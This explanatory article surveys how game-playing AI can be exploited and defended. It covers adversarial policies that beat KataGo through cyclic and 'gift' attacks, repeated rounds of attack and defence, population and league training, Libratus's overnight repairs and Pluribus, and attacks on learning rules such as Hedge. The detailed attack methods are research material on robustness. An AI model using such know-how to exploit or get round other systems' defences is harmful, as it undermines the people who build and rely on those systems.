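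In the layered model, any cycle must lie within one layer, so KataGo, its adversary and a novice who beats the adversary would belong to the same layer. Nash clusters don't separate them either. If these were the only three players, each would have a probability of about one third in the equilibrium, so all three would be in the top cluster.

The theory is consistent with this, because it describes all possible strategies and KataGo may still be far from perfect play. A program that played Go perfectly would beat both KataGo and the adversary. But if KataGo is still in the wide part of the top, we can't infer from a program's superhuman strength that it is past the skill levels where most cycles occur.

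The experiments on small boards could easily have missed this kind of cycle because their strategies came from standard search programs with different settings, and none had trained to beat a particular opponent. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that a learning program can produce weak, highly exploitable strategies that still beat the opponents it trained against, and that cycles may therefore affect programs more than people.

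## Do these training methods make a frozen player hard to exploit?

The best test of any of these methods is a new opponent that trains after the player is frozen. Games against the old opponents are a weaker test, because the player has practised against them. Researchers have run the stronger test on Go programs, two small simulated games and a fighting game. These training methods usually made attacks more difficult, but new attackers could still win.

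The largest experiments used KataGo. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three defences against the cyclic attack, in which an adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captures the ring. They used the original attack's method to train new adversaries against a frozen copy of each defended program.

The last column of the table gives the computation used to train each adversary as a percentage of the computation used to train its victim. This includes the training of any earlier adversary that the new one started from. An attacker could always repeat the victim's whole training, which would take 100% of the computation and win half the games, since a player breaks even against its own copy. An attack that wins more than half its games with less than 100% therefore exposes a real weakness. The adversaries all used 600 visits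 a move.

| Defended program | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Attack's share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 (gift attack) | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 (cyclic attack) | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Same program and attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 (cyclic attack) | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Same program and attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence (final attacker) | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
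| Same program and attack | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds (separately trained attacker) | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

### Training on attack positions

KataGo's developers began the first defence in December 2022, when they started 0.08% of its practice games from handwritten positions based on the cyclic attack. They raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found more variants. KataGo learned to beat the original adversary, but after Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further, it won 47% of its games against the May 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits.

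Tseng and colleagues attacked the December 2023 version, which had trained on such positions for a year. Their cyclic adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. (Their introduction also mentions a 92% win rate after further training, but doesn't say how much KataGo searched, so that figure is hard to compare with the others.)

Another adversary, which started from an early version that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, found a new "gift attack". KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones for no benefit. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but doing so would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. The adversary uses the delay to rescue a group that had looked dead. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its input marks the forbidden moves. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, above the 64 visits at which the researchers judge this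 version of KataGo to be superhuman, but it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

In February 2024 the developer added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then took the adversary from May 2023 and trained it for another 293 GPU-days. It learned to make KataGo build a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of games even at 65,536 visits.

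These variants are barely different to a human. An amateur can stop any of the cyclic attacks by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring is in danger. Tseng and colleagues call a program "human-robust" if a person of ordinary skill could not consistently get a much better result by taking over at well-chosen moments. None of the defended programs met this standard. KataGo had seen many examples of the attack in training, but apparently did not learn the general defense that an amateur would learn from them.

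### Nine rounds of attack and defence

If each defence leads to a new attack, a developer could keep alternating between training the defender and training the attacker until no new attack works. Tseng and colleagues did this for nine rounds, starting with the 2022 version of KataGo and the original adversary. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Once its win rate stopped improving, the researchers froze it and trained the adversary to beat it. Games from earlier rounds stayed in KataGo's training data, so it didn't forget how to beat earlier adversaries.

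Defending against any one attack took little compute. The original adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, while KataGo's first round of defence took 61, and its results had levelled off after 14. Over all nine rounds, the defence used 282 GPU-days and the search for new attacks used 5,114, about 18 times as much. The last attack, which served only to test the finished program, accounts for 1,005 of those GPU-days. Without it, the search still used almost 15 times as much compute as the defence.

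The final adversary beat the finished program in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. But its earlier versions had trained against all the intermediate versions of the defender, an advantage an outside attacker would lack. The researchers therefore trained two more adversaries that had never played against those versions. These adversaries won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096.

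The defence may therefore have made the program harder for an outsider to attack when it searches deeply. But two failed attempts are limited evidence. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The final adversary also found such a strategy against the defended program, even though it never trained against more than 512 visits.

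The defence also reduced KataGo's ordinary strength. With both programs at 4,096 visits, the undefended 2022 version won 66% of its games against the final defended version, a lead of about 115 Elo points. A developer choosing by rating would therefore pick the undefended version.

### A different kind of network

If David Wu was right that KataGo misjudges rings because its network passes information only between nearby points, a vision transformer should judge them better. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch through self-play for 563 GPU-days. It was weaker than KataGo with the same amount of search, but they estimate that it matched top human players at 32,768 visits. It also won two of three games against professionals.

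The original adversary, which had never played the vision transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The table lists the compute for this attack as 467% of the victim's because the vision transformer had so little training. Most of that compute went to the adversary's original training against KataGo. Adapting it took about 409 GPU-days, or 73% of what the vision transformer had used. The attack still shows that changing the architecture didn't remove the weakness.

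Tseng and colleagues instead suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that practises only against an opponent that chooses moves the same way may never reach the positions that would reveal its mistake. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other architecture, would solve the problem.

KataGo itself moved towards transformers in 2026. Its release notes, reposted in NewReleases' *github lightvector/KataGo v1.16.5*, list experimental support for training them. A Go analysis service later switched to KataGo's strongest transformer network and reported stronger analysis with fewer misreadings in complicated fights, according to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. These improvements in ordinary play don't show how the new networks would fare against an adversary trained to beat them, and the earlier experiment gives little reason to expect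 the architecture alone to protect them.

### More opponents

Tseng and colleagues suggest that a method such as PSRO might find strategies like the cyclic attack and remove the weakness during training. The direct evidence for population methods comes from much smaller games.

In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) trained a player against a group of opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. The player and its opponents took turns learning. The researchers then froze the player, trained new adversaries against it, and counted how many steps of play the adversaries needed before they won more often than the player did.

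In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid with obstacles and score by hitting each other with a beam. Against players trained by self-play for 25 million steps, adversaries needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to learn to exploit them. Training against larger populations generally raised this number, and 80 opponents almost doubled it. But each opponent trained for as long as the player did, so training with 80 opponents took 81 times as much computation as self-play.

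The gain also depended on how long the adversary trained. Adversaries that kept training eventually beat the population-trained players on average, while those attacking self-play players got worse after about 20 million steps, so self-play looked more robust at the end of these longer runs. Czempin and Gleave think this may be because attacks on self-play players are less stable. Results varied widely, and some self-play players were hard to beat from the start.

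Training against more opponents did not always help. In Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target and the other has to work it out. Training against two opponents made the second player much harder to exploit, but 16 opponents were no better than two. The researchers suggest this game has only a handful of broad strategies, while Laser Tag allows more variation. The attack on Simple Push worked only after they modified the game to let the players send each other messages that had no effect on it. A good player would ignore these messages, but they gave the adversary another way to confuse its victim.

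Doubling the attacker's work could still help if the attacker has limited access. Czempin and Gleave give the example of a player behind an online service that restricts how often anyone can query it. An attacker with its own copy of the player would not have this limit.

### Leagues in a fighting game

PSRO and league training choose opponents more deliberately than methods that vary only the random starting weights. *FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compared them with simpler methods in the video game Street Fighter II. Both players controlled the same character and learned from images of the screen. The league had a main agent, a main exploiter and two league exploiters for each side.

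The researchers froze the highest-rated player from each method and trained an exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. The table gives separate results for players on the left and right of the screen. The baseline had trained only against the game's built-in opponent and was also the starting point for the population methods. In "independent learning", two players train against each other.

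| Training method | Best Elo (left / right) | Exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in opponent only | Not listed | 99% / 99% |
| Independent learning | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Fictitious play with neural networks | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League training | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

League training and PSRO reduced the exploiter's win rate compared with the baseline, but the frozen players still lost about nine games in ten. On the left side, the league's best player was rated 600 Elo points above the best player from independent learning, a gap that corresponds to winning about 97% of games between them. Yet a dedicated exploiter beat the league player almost as often as one beat the independently trained player, and on the right side the league player did slightly worse against exploiters. These averages come from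 three runs with margins of up to five percentage points, so they don't show a clear difference in exploitability between league training and independent learning.

People also beat the players fairly consistently by staying defensive and using well-timed low kicks, although the players could defend themselves when a person attacked.

However, these players were not especially strong. The game's built-in opponents, with Elo ratings of 1,395 and 1,541, could beat most of them. Li and colleagues also trained at a much smaller scale than AlphaStar's league and without the human recordings it had relied on heavily. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what these methods achieve with modest resources than of the best a league could do.

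### Programs evolved against all past champions

Practising against every earlier champion can make a player better against opponents it has never met, even if it doesn't protect against a dedicated attacker. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues studied this in *Digital Red Queen* (2026) using Core War, a game in which short programs called warriors share a simulated computer's memory and try to make each other crash. The language model GPT-4.1 mini wrote and modified the warriors, and a search procedure kept the best of each behavioural type.

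They first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 fixed programs written by people. Of these programs, 283 lost to or tied with at least one of the warriors. But the average warrior beat or tied only 27.9% of the programs, so training against a single target had mostly produced specialists.

In the main experiment, each round evolved a new warrior to fight the champions of earlier rounds. All the old champions fight in the same memory, and the method does not calculate a weight for each one as PSRO does. Kumar and colleagues ran this process from 96 starting programs and tested the resulting warriors on 317 human-written programs that they had not trained against. The share of these programs that a warrior could beat or tie rose over the rounds.

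Cycles of three champions became 77% less common when each round used the last ten champions as opponents rather than only the latest. But performance against unseen programs improved however many past champions each round used. Every version started its search from all the past champions, so even those that fought only the latest one could build on earlier work.

One of the stronger warriors beat or tied 84.5% of the human programs, so it lost to about 49 of them. An attacker could beat this warrior by trying the existing programs in turn, without evolving a new one. The programmers had not designed them to beat this warrior, so the test measures performance against a varied group of unfamiliar opponents. This is closer to the population return in the rock-paper-scissors benchmark than to exploitability.

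### An exact comparison of training methods

The results of all these experiments depend on how good the attackers were. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) avoided this dependence in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* by choosing games small enough for a computer to find the exact best response in about 30 to 90 seconds.

The five games were Liar's Dice and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex. In Liar's Dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice, and they take turns making higher claims about all four dice until one accuses the other of lying. In Hex, players try to connect opposite sides of the board. Neither player can see the other's moves in these versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex. A player who picks an occupied space must choose again in one version of each game, and loses the turn in the other. A player can face between 6 million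 and 27 million distinguishable situations in the five games, far more than in toy games such as Leduc poker.

The measure, half of NashConv, is what a best-responding opponent would win on average if it played each seat half the time. A value of zero means no opponent could do better than break even across the two seats, although one seat may have a large advantage. In one version of hidden Hex, for example, the first player can guarantee a win.

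Rudolph and colleagues compared seven methods. Three represented the families designed to find equilibria: the neural version of fictitious play, PSRO for double oracle, and ESCHER for *counterfactual regret minimization*. Regret minimization tracks how much better other actions would have done at each decision and shifts towards those actions; its average strategy approaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. A fourth method, R-NaD, came from the team that used it to play the board game Stratego.

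The other three were general-purpose *policy gradient* methods, which gradually raise the probability of actions that lead to higher payoffs. Their shared approach is easiest to see in magnetic mirror descent, which updates a strategy $\pi_t$ like this:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{A\sim\pi}[q(A)] - \alpha\,\text{KL}(\pi,\rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\text{KL}(\pi,\pi_t).$$

The first term favours actions with a high estimated value $q$. KL measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. The second term uses it to keep the strategy close to a reference strategy $\rho$, such as random play, and the third uses it to limit how much each update changes the strategy. The settings $\alpha$ and $\eta$ control the strength of these effects. In rock-paper-scissors, the pull towards random play makes the strategy less likely to swing fully from rock to paper to scissors, as it can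 in plain self-play.

For each method and game, the researchers tried 50 settings three times each, then ran the best five settings ten more times, for a total of 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each. None of the four specialised methods outperformed the general-purpose ones. ESCHER did poorly in all five games. PSRO sometimes found an exact equilibrium in one version of Hex, but did badly in most of the other games. R-NaD and the neural version of fictitious play came close to the general-purpose methods or matched them in a few cases. Matches between the trained players gave a similar ranking.

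This result seriously challenges the assumption that a method built on best responses will produce a less exploitable player in practice. It does not contradict the proofs that fictitious play and double oracle reach an equilibrium, because those proofs assume accurate best responses and enough rounds, while PSRO has to divide its 10 million steps among many separate training problems. The result also does not support plain self-play with ordinary settings, because the general-purpose methods were encouraged to randomise more than is usual for single-player tasks. Rudolph and colleagues think earlier comparisons may have missed good settings for this reason.

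The experiment also tested only the original version of PSRO, not Anytime PSRO or the many other variants, and did not include league training. Four of the five games are similar, and all five have hidden information, so a good player generally has to randomise. Go has none, and KataGo's problem there was that it misjudged certain positions, not that it played predictably. Rudolph and colleagues say they have not established that their hypothesis is true. Their preliminary tests suggested that all seven methods would keep becoming less exploitable after 10 million steps, so longer training could change the ranking.

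## How did Libratus repair its strategy between sessions?

Libratus, the poker program that beat four professionals in January 2017, used its opponents' bets to find weaknesses in its own strategy. Each night of the 20-day match, it computed replies to bets that it had until then only rounded to a similar size. Brown and Sandholm call this part of the program the "self-improver". The other two parts are the blueprint, a strategy computed before the match, and nested subgame solving, which computed a more exact strategy during a hand.

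### The blueprint

Two-player no-limit hold'em has four betting rounds. Each player gets two private cards before the first round, sees three shared cards before the second, and sees one more before each of the last two.

Libratus's blueprint covered a limited set of bet sizes, mostly simple fractions or multiples of the pot. Libratus kept every hand distinct in the first two rounds, but sorted the 55 million hands in the third round into 2.5 million groups and the 2.4 billion in the fourth into 1.25 million. It then played this simplified game against itself, using a form of counterfactual regret minimization to approach an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm made this about three times faster by often skipping actions that had done very badly so far, which let them solve a more detailed version of the game. Computing the blueprint took roughly three million core-hours (a core-hour is one processor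 core running for one hour).

Libratus followed the blueprint only early in a hand. From the third round onwards, it used the blueprint only to estimate how much each hand was worth, and computed a new strategy to play.

### Safe and unsafe subgame solving

The best play in poker depends partly on what the opponent could have earned by acting differently earlier. A poker program therefore can't choose a move by looking only at the current state of the game and what might follow, as a chess program can.

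A small coin game shows why. One player sees the result of a coin toss and may "sell" the coin, which earns her 50 cents if it is heads and costs her 50 cents if it is tails. If she doesn't sell, her opponent guesses the result. She loses a dollar if the guess is correct and wins a dollar if it is wrong.

If the opponent always guesses heads, she sells when the coin is heads and plays on when it is tails, for an average gain of 75 cents. If he always guesses tails, she does the reverse and gains an average of 25 cents. His best strategy is to guess heads a quarter of the time. Playing on then gives her the same average result as selling, a gain of 50 cents with heads and a loss of 50 cents with tails, so her overall average is zero. If the two sale prices were swapped, he would have to guess heads three-quarters of the time, even though the guessing part of the game would be unchanged.

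The part of the game that starts when she plays on is a *subgame*. *Unsafe subgame solving* assumes the opponent reached it by following the blueprint. Suppose the blueprint has her play on whatever the coin shows. Heads and tails then seem equally likely, so every guess looks equally good and the solver might always guess heads. She can exploit this by selling whenever the coin is heads.

*Safe subgame solving* lets the opponent choose, for each hand she might hold, between entering the subgame and taking a payoff equal to the blueprint's estimate of that hand's value there. In the coin game, these payoffs are 50 cents for heads and −50 cents for tails. If he guesses heads with probability $p$, entering earns her $1-2p$ dollars with heads and $2p-1$ with tails. He needs $p \ge 1/4$ to stop her gaining by entering with heads and $p \le 1/4$ to stop her gaining by entering with tails, so the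 solver finds the correct strategy, $p = 1/4$.

This relies on the blueprint's estimates. Brown and Sandholm prove that if every estimate is within $\Delta$ of the correct value, the new strategy's exploitability is at most $2\Delta$ above the lowest achievable by changing only those subgames. Earlier safe methods used upper limits on the opponent's payoffs instead. Those methods guaranteed that the new strategy would be no more exploitable than the blueprint, but they tended to play too cautiously. Brown and Sandholm gave up that stricter guarantee for better results in practice.

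They also let Libratus give less weight to hands that a sensible opponent would already have folded. A two and a seven of different suits is considered the worst starting hand, and keeping it is a costly mistake. Libratus can let that hand earn a little more later, as long as the gain is smaller than the loss from that mistake, and concentrate on defending against likelier hands.

In *nested* subgame solving, Libratus repeated the calculation whenever the opponent bet an amount the calculation had not included. It computed a reply to the exact bet instead of rounding it to an amount that had been included. Libratus also increased or decreased all its bet sizes in each subgame by a random amount of up to 8%, so the professionals kept facing unfamiliar bets.

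### Tests in smaller games

Brown and Sandholm tested these methods in simplified forms of poker small enough for them to calculate exploitability exactly. In the first test, the program solved a subgame once, at the start of the last betting round. Both players could use only two bet sizes, so no unfamiliar bets came up. The table gives exploitability in mbb per hand.

| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
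|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe solving | 5.51 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Safe solving | 22.6 | 9.84 | 72.6 |

Safe solving made the program less than a quarter as exploitable in all three games. Unsafe solving reduced exploitability even more in the small two-round game, but in the large one it made the program almost ten times as exploitable as the blueprint alone.

In the second test, the program's blueprint included only two of the three legal bet sizes, but its opponent could use all three. When the program rounded the missing size to one it knew, its exploitability was 1,465 mbb a hand. Nested unsafe solving reduced this to 148, and nested safe solving to 119. Rounding had therefore caused most of the weakness, at least in this small game.

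In matches of the full game, the version with nested solving beat Baby Tartanian8 by 63 mbb a hand, with a 95% margin of error of 28, while the raw blueprint roughly broke even.

Libratus used unsafe solving for the first subgame of the third round, because safe solving there would have required about 50 times as much storage for the blueprint. It then used safe solving after each further bet or raise.

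### What happened overnight

Nested solving rarely helped in the first two rounds. The solver would have had to simplify the rest of the hand heavily because so much of it remained, and the result would probably have been no better than the blueprint. Libratus therefore usually rounded unfamiliar bets in those rounds. The self-improver added new bet sizes to the blueprint for the first round.

Suppose the blueprint can reply to opening-round bets of half the pot, the whole pot and twice the pot, and the professionals start betting 70% of the pot. Libratus would deal with this bet as follows:

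1. **Record the day's bets.** Both sides received a full record of every hand each evening, including the cards of players who had folded. The self-improver used the professionals' bets but ignored their cards.
2. **Score the gaps.** A bet of size $x$ between two known sizes $A$ and $B$ adds the smaller of $x-A$ and $B-x$ to that gap's score, with bets measured as fractions of the pot. Each 70% bet adds 0.2, so 40 of them give the gap between half the pot and the whole pot a score of 8. Ten bets of one and a half times the pot give the next gap a score of 5, because each is 0.5 away from the nearest known size.
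3. **Choose a size to add.** Libratus picks the two gaps with the highest scores and adds the size $(A+B+2AB)/(A+B+2)$ to each. For the gap between half the pot and the whole pot, this is $2.5/3.5$, or about 71% of the pot. A standard rounding rule would round a bet of that size up or down equally often.
4. **Compute a reply.** Libratus solves the part of the game that follows a 71% bet, while also letting the simulated opponent choose a common size that the blueprint already covers. Without this alternative, the solver would assume that the opponent uses 71% bets with every hand worth betting, and could misjudge which cards such a bet suggests. It keeps only the reply to the new size.
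5. **Add the reply in the morning.** If the calculation has come close enough to a stable answer, the reply joins the blueprint. Libratus can then treat a 70% bet as 71% instead of rounding it to half the pot or the whole pot.

Libratus also computed a reply to the most common bet size of the day without giving the simulated opponent a familiar alternative. Omitting the alternative made the reply riskier, so Libratus used it only against a player who had chosen that size for his last eight bets in the same situation. The professionals changed their bet sizes almost every day, so these replies played little part in the match.

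Libratus ran three calculations a night, one for each of the two gaps and one for the most common size. Each calculation used 196 of the supercomputer's nodes. Over the whole match, these calculations took about 1.5 million core-hours, roughly the same as nested solving.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, issued after the match, quotes Sandholm as saying that an algorithm analysed the holes that the professionals had "identified and exploited", ranked them and patched the top three each night. Brown and Sandholm's paper also gives three as the usual number, but its method ranks bets by how often they occurred and how far they were from a known size, not by how much money Libratus lost to them. A popular bet could therefore rank highly without having earned the professionals anything. Libratus also left out any reply that wasn't ready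 by morning, so it may have added fewer than three on some days. Spice's (2017) *Carnegie Mellon Reveals Inner Workings of Victorious AI*, which refers to "potential holes", is closer to the paper.

### Why it did not target the professionals' mistakes

Programs that learn from their opponents usually look for mistakes to exploit. If an opponent folds too often, for example, the program can bluff more. But a program that bluffs too much will lose money once the opponent starts calling. Brown and Sandholm give this as their reason for avoiding such adjustments: trying to exploit an opponent generally makes a player exploitable too. (They mention one exception, a family of conservative methods that limit the risk.)

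Libratus's self-improver looked for replies that would hold up against anyone who made the same bet, so Brown and Sandholm describe its repairs as universal. The professionals' bets influenced which replies Libratus computed, but it did not base those replies on the professionals' habits. Brown and Sandholm say this was true only "to a first approximation", because the riskier replies to the most common bet size made some use of a player's habits.

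Brown and Sandholm could bound the exploitability of a repair only when it added a reply to the first action of the hand. For replies to later bets in the opening round, they relied on experiments, in which the method usually produced strategies with low exploitability.

### The match

Libratus played 120,000 hands against Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, all specialists in the two-player game. The four professionals shared a $200,000 prize pool, most of it divided according to their results. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers paired them and gave each the cards that Libratus held against his partner.

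The conditions gave the professionals a good chance to find weaknesses. They could study the records with software every evening, bring in outside help and agree on which bets to test. They also chose to play for 20 consecutive days, which left Libratus as little time as possible for repairs.

Libratus won by an average of 147 mbb a hand and beat all four professionals individually. By Brown and Sandholm's calculation, a result this good would have had a probability of about 0.0002 if the two sides had really been equal. That treats the hands as independent, which is only roughly true because both sides changed their play during the match. The university's statement gives Libratus's total lead as $1,766,250 in chips, which works out at the same 147 mbb. (Spice and GeekWire (2017) give the margin as 14.7 big blinds per game, but this should be per 100 hands.)

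By the end of its match against the professionals, Libratus was playing about half its hands with a strategy that came from the overnight repairs, but the published results don't show how much the repairs added to its winnings. The matches against Baby Tartanian8 compared versions of Libratus with and without nested solving but did not test the self-improver, which was part of every version the professionals faced.

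Comparing its early and late results would not settle the question either. Sandholm said the professionals began to play more aggressively early in the hand, which he thought was meant to avoid the later rounds, where Libratus had the advantage. According to GeekWire, Chou was most surprised by the program's ability to "learn every day and get better". This fits what the self-improver was doing, but a player who keeps losing might have the same impression for other reasons. *Depth-limited solving for imperfect-information games*, which Brown and Sandholm wrote with Brandon Amos, credits superhuman play mainly to nested solving.

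The repairs also covered only a few bet sizes in the first round, so other weaknesses probably remained. Card Player reports that Brown thought Libratus could be improved a lot, and that an updated program could in theory beat it by as much as 50 big blinds per 100 hands. That would be 500 mbb a hand, more than three times Libratus's margin over the professionals.

### Pluribus had no overnight repairs

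Pluribus, the six-player program, came out two years later. Its strategy did not adapt to its opponents' habits, and Brown and Sandholm do not describe any component like Libratus's self-improver.

Pluribus needed overnight repairs less than Libratus did because it could solve subgames much earlier in the hand. It did this from the second betting round onwards, and in the first round if a bet was far enough from the sizes in its precomputed strategy. It rounded first-round bets that were close to one of those sizes. Each search took between 1 and 33 seconds, so Pluribus could respond during the hand to bets that Libratus might have needed a night of calculation to handle.

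This was possible because Pluribus did not search to the end of the hand. Where it stopped, it assumed each player could continue with any of four strategies: the blueprint, or one of three versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, estimate that stopping early reduced the computing power and memory needed by a factor of at least 100,000. Pluribus's blueprint was also much cheaper to compute. It took 12,400 core-hours, which cost about $144 at cloud prices at the time.

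Pluribus played in two formats:

| Format | Hands | Pluribus's average win (mbb a hand) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus and five professionals | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |
| Five copies of Pluribus and one professional | 10,000 | 32 | 15 |

In the second format, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson played 5,000 hands each. The average win in both formats was statistically significant in one-sided tests, after a correction for luck, but it was only about twice the standard error, so its true size is uncertain. After the paper was finished, Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best six-player professional, also played 5,000 hands against five copies. He lost by only 5 mbb a hand, with a standard error of 10, according to comments from an online discussion reproduced in gwern's *Pluribus*.

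In the same discussion, Brown said Pluribus's results showed no sign of declining over the 12 days of play in the first format, and that the professionals did not seem to have found a weakness. But this was a much less demanding test than the Libratus match. It had a twelfth as many hands, and the organisers asked the professionals not to discuss the experiment with anyone during it. They knew which player was Pluribus and could look for patterns in its play, but they couldn't pool their findings every evening as Libratus's opponents had.

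People repaired Pluribus during its development. According to a press report that gwern quotes, Elias found weaknesses in games that spring, including a tendency to bluff too often. The researchers then modified and retrained the program, and Elias said he could no longer find any holes. Another commenter in gwern's thread reported second-hand that one of the professionals who took part thought the program definitely still had holes, but the commenter did not say what they were.

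Brown and Sandholm point out that people learned to beat the StarCraft II and Dota 2 programs with experience. They suggest this may be because the programs' training methods don't guarantee an equilibrium. Pluribus's method doesn't guarantee one with six players either, so its results are evidence of strong play but don't prove that a patient opponent could not exploit it.

The table compares how the two poker programs and AlphaStar could change.

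| Program | What changes | When | In response to what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus | Strategy for the rest of the hand | Usually from the third betting round | Cards and bets in that hand |
| Libratus | Blueprint's replies to opening-round bets | Overnight | Bet sizes the professionals had used |
| Pluribus | Strategy for the next part of the hand | From the second betting round, or the first after an unusual bet | Cards and bets in that hand |
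| AlphaStar | Network weights | Only during training | Results of games against the league |

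## Can a player with frozen weights adapt, and can a player that learns be exploited?

Libratus changed its strategy overnight, but it used the same procedure to update it throughout the match. A learning rule that never changes is itself a fixed strategy for the whole match, so an opponent who knows the rule can look for a best response to it. Depending on the rule, the learner may lose very little to such an opponent or lose every round. Players with frozen weights vary just as much, since some can change their play considerably in response to what they have seen.

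### Predicting a player that learns

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One player, the matcher, wins a point if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. The value of the game is zero, and each player's equilibrium strategy is to toss a fair coin.

Suppose the matcher uses fictitious play. It best-responds to the opponent's past frequencies by showing whichever side the opponent has shown more often, or heads if the counts are equal. An opponent who knows this can predict the matcher's choice every round and show the other side.

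| Round | Opponent's earlier heads and tails | Matcher shows | Opponent shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | Heads | Tails |
| 2 | 0, 1 | Tails | Heads |
| 3 | 1, 1 | Heads | Tails |
| 4 | 1, 2 | Tails | Heads |

The pattern continues for as long as they play, and the matcher loses every round. Yet after any even number of rounds, both players have shown heads half the time, so the matcher's average strategy is safe. The matcher loses because, as *Neural Networks, Game Theory and Time Series Generation* points out, a fictitious player's choice at any moment is deterministic.

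The opponent doesn't have to know the rule in advance. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (2024) studies players with predictable habits, such as repeating a move that won and changing one that lost. Suppose a player in matching pennies follows one of 1,000 deterministic rules. Each round, the opponent can guess the side that most of the remaining rules predict, then discard every rule that was wrong. Each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so the opponent guesses wrong at most nine times, however long the match is.

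In that paper's main setting, the opponent can't see the payoffs either, and has to work out which moves win by watching how the player reacts. A player that always makes the same move reveals nothing about the payoffs, so it can be harder to exploit than a player that learns.

### Regret and the Hedge algorithm

A learner can protect itself by randomising and by changing its probabilities gradually. The usual measure of how well this works is *regret*, which is the total payoff that the best single action, chosen with hindsight, would have earned over the whole match, minus the learner's own expected total. A learner is called *no-regret* if its average regret per round approaches zero as the match gets longer.

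Hedge, an algorithm by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, is a standard example. If $G_i$ is the total that action $i$ would have earned so far, Hedge plays it next with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\eta G_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta G_j}}.$$

The learning rate $\eta$ controls how strongly Hedge favours actions that have done well. *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) gives the guarantee for $N$ actions and $T$ rounds. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, total regret is at most $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$. Dividing by $T$ gives

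$$\text{average regret} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2T}}.$$

For three actions and 1,000 rounds, this is about 0.023 a round. Payoffs in rock-paper-scissors run from −1 to +1, a range twice as wide, so the limit there is about 0.047. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, show that Hedge's worst case is this bad, and that varying the learning rate during the match could reduce the worst-case regret by at most a third.

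In a zero-sum game, low regret limits how much anyone can exploit the learner. By the minimax theorem, whatever the frequencies of the opponent's moves over the match, at least one of the learner's actions would have earned an average of at least the value of the game. Hedge falls short of the best action by no more than its regret, so its average payoff is at least the value of the game minus 0.047. This holds even if the opponent knows the algorithm, its settings and every past move, as long as it can't see the current random draw.

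Hedge can also profit from an opponent's mistakes. Against the player fixed at 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors, constant paper gains 0.25 a round on average, so Hedge gains at least 0.20 a round on average over 1,000 rounds. The uniform mix would gain nothing, but it avoids the small loss that is possible with Hedge.

But a learner can have low regret and still win far less than it could. Suppose an opponent always copies the learner's previous move. The learner could win every round after the first by cycling through rock, paper and scissors in that order. No single action would have done well against the opponent's sequence of moves, so a learner that only broke even would have almost no regret.

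### What an opponent can still gain

The alternating opponent from matching pennies can also profit from Hedge, but far more slowly. In a 1,000-round match, Hedge starts each odd-numbered round with equal counts of heads and tails and shows each side half the time. Before each even-numbered round, tails is one ahead, so Hedge shows tails about 51.9% of the time. The opponent shows heads and gains an average of 0.037 points in each of these rounds, or about 19 points in total, compared with 1,000 against the fictitious player.

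Guo and Mu (2023), in *The Optimal Strategy against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games*, prove that the best play against Hedge in repeated two-by-two zero-sum games repeats the same sequence of moves, except during a short stretch of the match. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *No Coin Left Behind*, show that opponents can make similar gains against a family of algorithms that includes Hedge.

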